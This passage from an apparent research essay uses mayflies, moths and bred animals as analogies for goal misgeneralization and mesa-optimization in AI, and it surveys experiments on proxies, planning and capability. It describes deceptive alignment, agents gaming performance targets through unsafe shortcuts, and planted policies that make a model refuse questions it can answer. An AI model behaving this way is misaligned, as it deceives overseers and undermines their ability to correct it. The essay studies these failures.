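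The analogy holds only in part if a moth replaces the human. Selection shaped the moth, and the moth still acts against its own fitness, but it has no mesa-objective because it doesn't search through possible flight paths. A reed warbler feeding a cuckoo presumably doesn't search through ways of raising young either. Under these definitions, neither animal can have an inner alignment problem, so the definitions either miss a serious kind of failure or rightly exclude a less serious one.

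### Objectives in behaviour and objectives inside the system

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, the objective a system appears to pursue. In principle, an observer could recover the behavioural objective by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the system's behaviour. Even a bottle cap arguably has a behavioural objective, but it is just "behave like a bottle cap", which doesn't help predict anything new.

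A behavioural objective can be more informative for an animal that doesn't search than for a bottle cap, even if nothing inside the animal represents it as a goal. "Go to whatever polarizes light most strongly" briefly describes the behaviour of the flies beside the Hudson's tributaries, and it mostly held for trays that polarized light more strongly than any natural water. But the observer has to see the right situations, because someone who watched mayflies only at streams couldn't tell whether they were looking for water or for polarized light.

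Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured the behavioural objectives of neural networks in much this way. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes, and most of the agents then got a second round of training, usually with a different object. Afterwards they put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which one it reached first. If an agent's choices are coherent, a single score *s* for each object should predict them:

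$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more popular object in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs. These agents had encountered only one object at a time in training, so training had not required their choices between two objects to be consistent.

The same measure would work on flies choosing between trays, since it requires no assumptions about planning. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to give a system a coherent objective, but they admit they don't know whether it is sufficient or necessary. The flies' behavior suggests that search isn't necessary, and the maze agents' behavior may too, unless they plan their routes internally.

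Whether a system represents its objective should matter more the further conditions change. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer to pursue its objective more robustly than other systems, because it works out its actions from that objective. A mayfly can reach asphalt only by flying and landing as she would at a stream. A planner that valued polarized light could find a route to it that none of its ancestors had taken.

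### A proxy and a change of conditions

Some people conclude from the animal cases that it should be easy to produce AI systems that diverge from their training objective. On this view, a system needs only to follow a proxy for that objective and meet conditions in which the proxy fails, whether or not its network contains an optimizer. This argument is useful if optimization comes in degrees, because it doesn't depend on where simple rules end and search begins.

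The classic evidence comes from the agents that ran past the coin. Langosco and colleagues also varied how often training put the coin in a random place, and the more often it did, the less often the agents ignored the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* repeated the experiment with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level. Agents trained this way found coins anywhere in the level, so a modest amount of variation was enough to teach them to seek the coin rather than the right-hand end. Similarly, if the flies' ancestors had occasionally met deadly surfaces that polarized light, their preference for such light might have become limited.

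*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if the training environment doesn't distinguish the intended goal from another one, the agent may learn the other goal and pursue it competently in other environments. The ambiguity is in the training environment, and the condition doesn't require the agent to plan.

The environment can be ambiguous in practice even if a few situations separate the goals. Suppose one training level in 1,000 separates the intended goal from a proxy, and an agent that follows the proxy scores zero there. Its average score falls by only 0.1 percent, which imperfect training may never correct. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training agents to keep their worst regret small instead. Regret is the gap between the best possible score in a level and the agent's own, so a large loss counts in full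 however rarely it occurs. In theory, this rules out goal misgeneralization. In simple grid worlds, existing methods of this type were more robust than training on random levels, though they didn't always find the solution the theory requires.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) gives the cleanest demonstration in language models, though an artificial one. The researchers taught a small model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. Alice answers correctly when a question is labelled A and refuses when it is labelled B. Bob does the reverse. At first, the model spoke as each character about half the time. The researchers then rewarded it for correct answers, using only questions labelled A. It came to speak as Alice almost every time, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 40 to 63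 percent. On the same questions labelled B, its accuracy fell from 40 percent to zero.

The model evidently could still answer, but it had learned a policy that earned the reward in training and failed outside it. Barzdukas and colleagues had put both characters there themselves, so they showed that such a failure can happen, but not how often it arises on its own.

This evidence supports the claim that divergence needs neither planning nor strong search, but it doesn't show how much harm to expect. The agents only missed a coin or refused to answer a quiz question, which is trivial compared with a mayfly losing its eggs.

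### Planning and the serious risks

Someone could accept all of this and still think that the serious risks require planning. On this view, an error made without planning stays local because it occurs only under certain conditions and the system does not resist correction. Part of the argument is that drives differ in how closely they specify behavior. The drive to blink specifies little beyond blinking, but the desire to end a disease leaves almost everything to reasoning, and it has led people to build vaccine factories, which their distant ancestors never did. An animal with only drives like blinking can go wrong only through actions it already has.

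The word "local" seems right for the range of actions, but it is misleading about the harm. Mayflies lose whole clutches through ordinary egg-laying. Developers also run many copies of the same model, so a condition that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others. The checkerspots at Schneider's Meadow were similarly uniform when grazing stopped.

Errors can also persist through attempts to correct them, even when the system does nothing to protect them. Brown and Young's agents still valued features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked those features. Barzdukas and colleagues built another model whose behaviour depended on the year attached to a task. Training on 2025 tasks improved its performance on those, but it still underperformed on tasks from 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 tasks didn't help with 2027. If a developer kept retraining this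 model on the latest tasks, it would still underperform on the next year's.

Still, a developer who noticed the pattern could train the model on tasks labelled 2027. But a system that plans could make the pattern much harder to notice. Hubinger and colleagues describe deceptive alignment, in which a system understands the base objective and pursues it during training only as a means to its own objective. Mayflies, by contrast, lay their eggs on the road whether or not biologists are watching.

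How much this matters for AI depends on whether trained networks plan, and at least some do. The best-studied example is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. The network learned from rewards, without a built-in planning procedure. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found plans in the network's internal activity and showed that altering those plans changed its moves.

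Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the method. Parts of the network's memory act as maps of future moves. High activity at a square on a "down" map means a box on that square will go down. The network extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. If a path runs into a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase it. If two usable paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. Erasing the stored contents of 37 randomly chosen path maps cut the network's success rate by 41 percent, while doing the same to 37 parts that don't store paths cut it by about 11 percent.

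Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that there are mesa-optimizers that can act in an environment. The network they studied does plan, but its internal objective differs from its reward, a mismatch that is nearly harmless. In training it loses 0.1 points for each step, yet the values it assigns to paths don't reflect their length. It usually takes the shorter path anyway, because a shorter path connects box and target sooner. The researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two paths.

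Evidence of hidden planning in language models is more modest. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave models unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the later word "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a". The largest model they analysed internally, with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), usually chose "an" when it was correct. It had internal features that stood for "accountant", and turning these off made "an" less likely. Even large models seldom planned far ahead when they completed rhyming couplets. Preparing for one word also falls short of planning as defined here, because the model needn't compare several outcomes.

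In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu (2026) tested longer plans by having models find paths through networks of points without writing out their reasoning. Very small models trained from scratch discovered strategies of up to three steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five after further training, and GPT-5.4 reached seven when given a few examples. Newer models may go further, and language models can make much longer plans when they write out their reasoning. The moth is a poor model for such systems, so it would be little reassurance about AI even if every animal that doesn't plan had suffered only mild losses.

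### Is evolution too different from training?

Perhaps none of these animals are good evidence about AI. One objection is that they merely fail at what they are doing, which is plausible for a moth tumbling near a lamp but less so for the flies. Mere failure clearly doesn't describe a language model that refuses questions it could answer. The more common objection is that natural selection and training are too different to compare.

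Most of that debate is about humans. The only other organisms Hubinger and colleagues name in their analogy are plants. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) uses other animals mainly as a contrast to humans. The "sharp left turn" is the idea that AI capabilities will improve suddenly and alignment will fail to keep up, as human abilities outpaced evolution. Pope attributes the human leap to culture. A brain that updates twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection makes one. In most species, that learning is lost when the animal dies. If culture preserves even a ten-thousandth of it, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

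Pope argues that AI training does not waste learning on a comparable scale. To repeat the human case, a developer would have to build an inner optimizer whose objective leaves out human goals, give it billions of times as much optimization as the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. This is a good reason not to expect the same kind of leap. But mayflies act against their own fitness without any of those conditions. Selection shaped their attraction to polarized light fairly directly, much as training adjusts a network's parameters, whereas many human goals also depend on what a person learns. In that respect, mayflies are more like trained networks than humans are.

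*The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, discusses animals that people have bred. These are arguably even better comparisons, because a breeder chooses the target. The pessimist cites insects selected for small populations, which began eating larvae instead of breeding less, and hens selected for laying the most eggs in their coop, which bullied their neighbours and made them lay less. The optimist answers that a more careful breeder could have foreseen such results. Training also provides far more guidance than evolution does, since natural selection depends only on which genes spread, while a language model learns from billions of examples of the right output.

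More guidance should leave fewer proxies that fit the training data, but it can't remove a proxy that fits every example. Adding more examples doesn't help if the coin is at the right-hand end in all of them.

Training may even handle such ties worse than selection does. Barzdukas and colleagues analyse an idealized model that mixes several fixed policies, where training changes only the share *w* of the time that each one is in control. If two policies earn the same reward *r*, and the average reward across all policies is *J*, their equations imply

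$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{w_1}{w_2} = (w_1 - w_2)(r - J).$$

While some other policy is still doing worse than these two, *r* is greater than *J*, so whichever of the two is already more common grows relative to the other. In a simple model of natural selection, two types with equal fitness keep the same ratio. Suppose two policies that always succeed start with shares of 50 and 30 percent, and one that always fails has the remaining 20. By the time the failing policy is down to 1 percent, the other two would be at about 62 and 37 percent under selection, and about 78 and 21 percent under training. If the 50 percent policy follows a proxy, training has made the proxy more dominant without any evidence in its favour. If it follows the intended goal, the same effect makes that goal more dominant. Training a real network also changes the policies themselves, as well as their shares, so this is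 only a hint of how the two processes might differ.

A more sweeping criticism is that humans, the analogy's main example of failure, are really a success. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* measures evolution's success by the number of copies of human genes, and puts humans more than 10,000 times above a typical great ape species. It adds that if intelligence often turned species away from reproduction, we should find the ruins of clever species that died out. Critics in the comments reply that selection favours genes that become more common relative to others, even if the total number of copies falls. They imagine a gene whose carriers breed slightly more than their neighbours, but each copy of which makes the whole species breed slightly less. Such a gene would spread even if it drove the species extinct.

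This dispute comes from using two different measures, and the animal cases make it easier to resolve. A mayfly species can be abundant while the females that reach a road lose all their eggs. We can see from the species' numbers that its inherited behaviour has worked well overall, and we can compare the road with the stream to see how much harm that behaviour does in new conditions. Both measures matter for AI, because a system could be useful on average and still fail badly in some situations. The missing ruins are weak evidence in any case, since humans are the only species known to have developed advanced technology.

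One can make a similar optimistic case from animals generally. Their brains have served their genes for about 540 million years, mostly through separate drives for food, mates and safety rather than a general wish for descendants. This may be useful to designers, because separate drives can check one another. But evolution produced these brains by discarding an enormous number of failures, and the animals we can study descend from the successes. Their record also mostly covers conditions like those their ancestors faced, so it would not have helped anyone predict that mayflies would lay eggs on asphalt, which they mistake for water.

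How much these criticisms matter depends on what the analogy is supposed to prove. The weaker claim is that a trained system may depart from its intended goal by some unknown amount when conditions change. Mayflies support that claim, and the coin experiment supports it more directly. Animals that don't plan can't establish the stronger claim that the departure will be catastrophic by default, and Pope is right that the human case can't simply be carried over to AI either.

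### Does divergence grow with capability?

Barzdukas and colleagues repeated their experiment with models of 1 to 27 billion parameters and saw the same basic pattern in all of them. Larger size did not prevent the pattern, but the result is weak evidence about failures that arise naturally, because they had trained the pattern into each model.

A less artificial test is *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), which puts AI agents under pressure to meet a performance target they could reach through unsafe shortcuts. It compares smaller and larger models from two families, and size had opposite effects in the two. The paper's explanation is that capability strengthens whatever already guides a model's plan, so a more capable model gets better at gaming the target if it is focused on the target, and better at recognising unsafe shortcuts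 if it is focused on its constraints. This fits the argument in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that better prediction helps a planner toward whatever goal it has. However, the agents were pursuing a target they had been given, so this isn't a clean case of goal misgeneralization.

Capable models might also fail in a less purposeful way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether a model's errors look like consistent pursuit of the wrong thing or like inconsistency. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

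$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is the error that stays the same on every attempt, and variance is the error that changes from one attempt to the next. A mayfly that always chose the road would have only bias, while one that chose differently every evening would have a lot of variance.

Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained networks of various sizes to imitate an optimizer step by step. The larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. The researchers take these results as a sign that advanced AI is more likely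 to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

But variance can make up a growing share of the error even as the total error shrinks. If squared bias falls from 4 to 1 and variance from 1 to 0.5, the total falls from 5 to 1.5, while variance's share rises from 20 to 33 percent. More importantly, Hägele and colleagues chose tasks where they thought the training objective was close to the intended one. They warn that when the two differ, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve and other errors shrink. The models they tested also date from 2025, well before the strongest current ones.

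A fair test would vary planning while keeping the learned goal fixed, and none of these experiments does that. The Sokoban network could be used for such a test, because it can be given more thinking time without changing its parameters. Showing it the opening position ten times before its first move raises its success rate by 4.7 percent. Researchers could train such a network on puzzles where every target is next to a wall, then test it on puzzles with targets in the open and empty squares along the walls. If it had learned to push boxes to the walls, they could vary its thinking time and count the boxes that ended up there. The count should stay about the same if divergence doesn't depend on search. If planning makes divergence worse, the network should push more boxes to the wrong squares when it has more thinking time, including to some squares it couldn't otherwise have reached.
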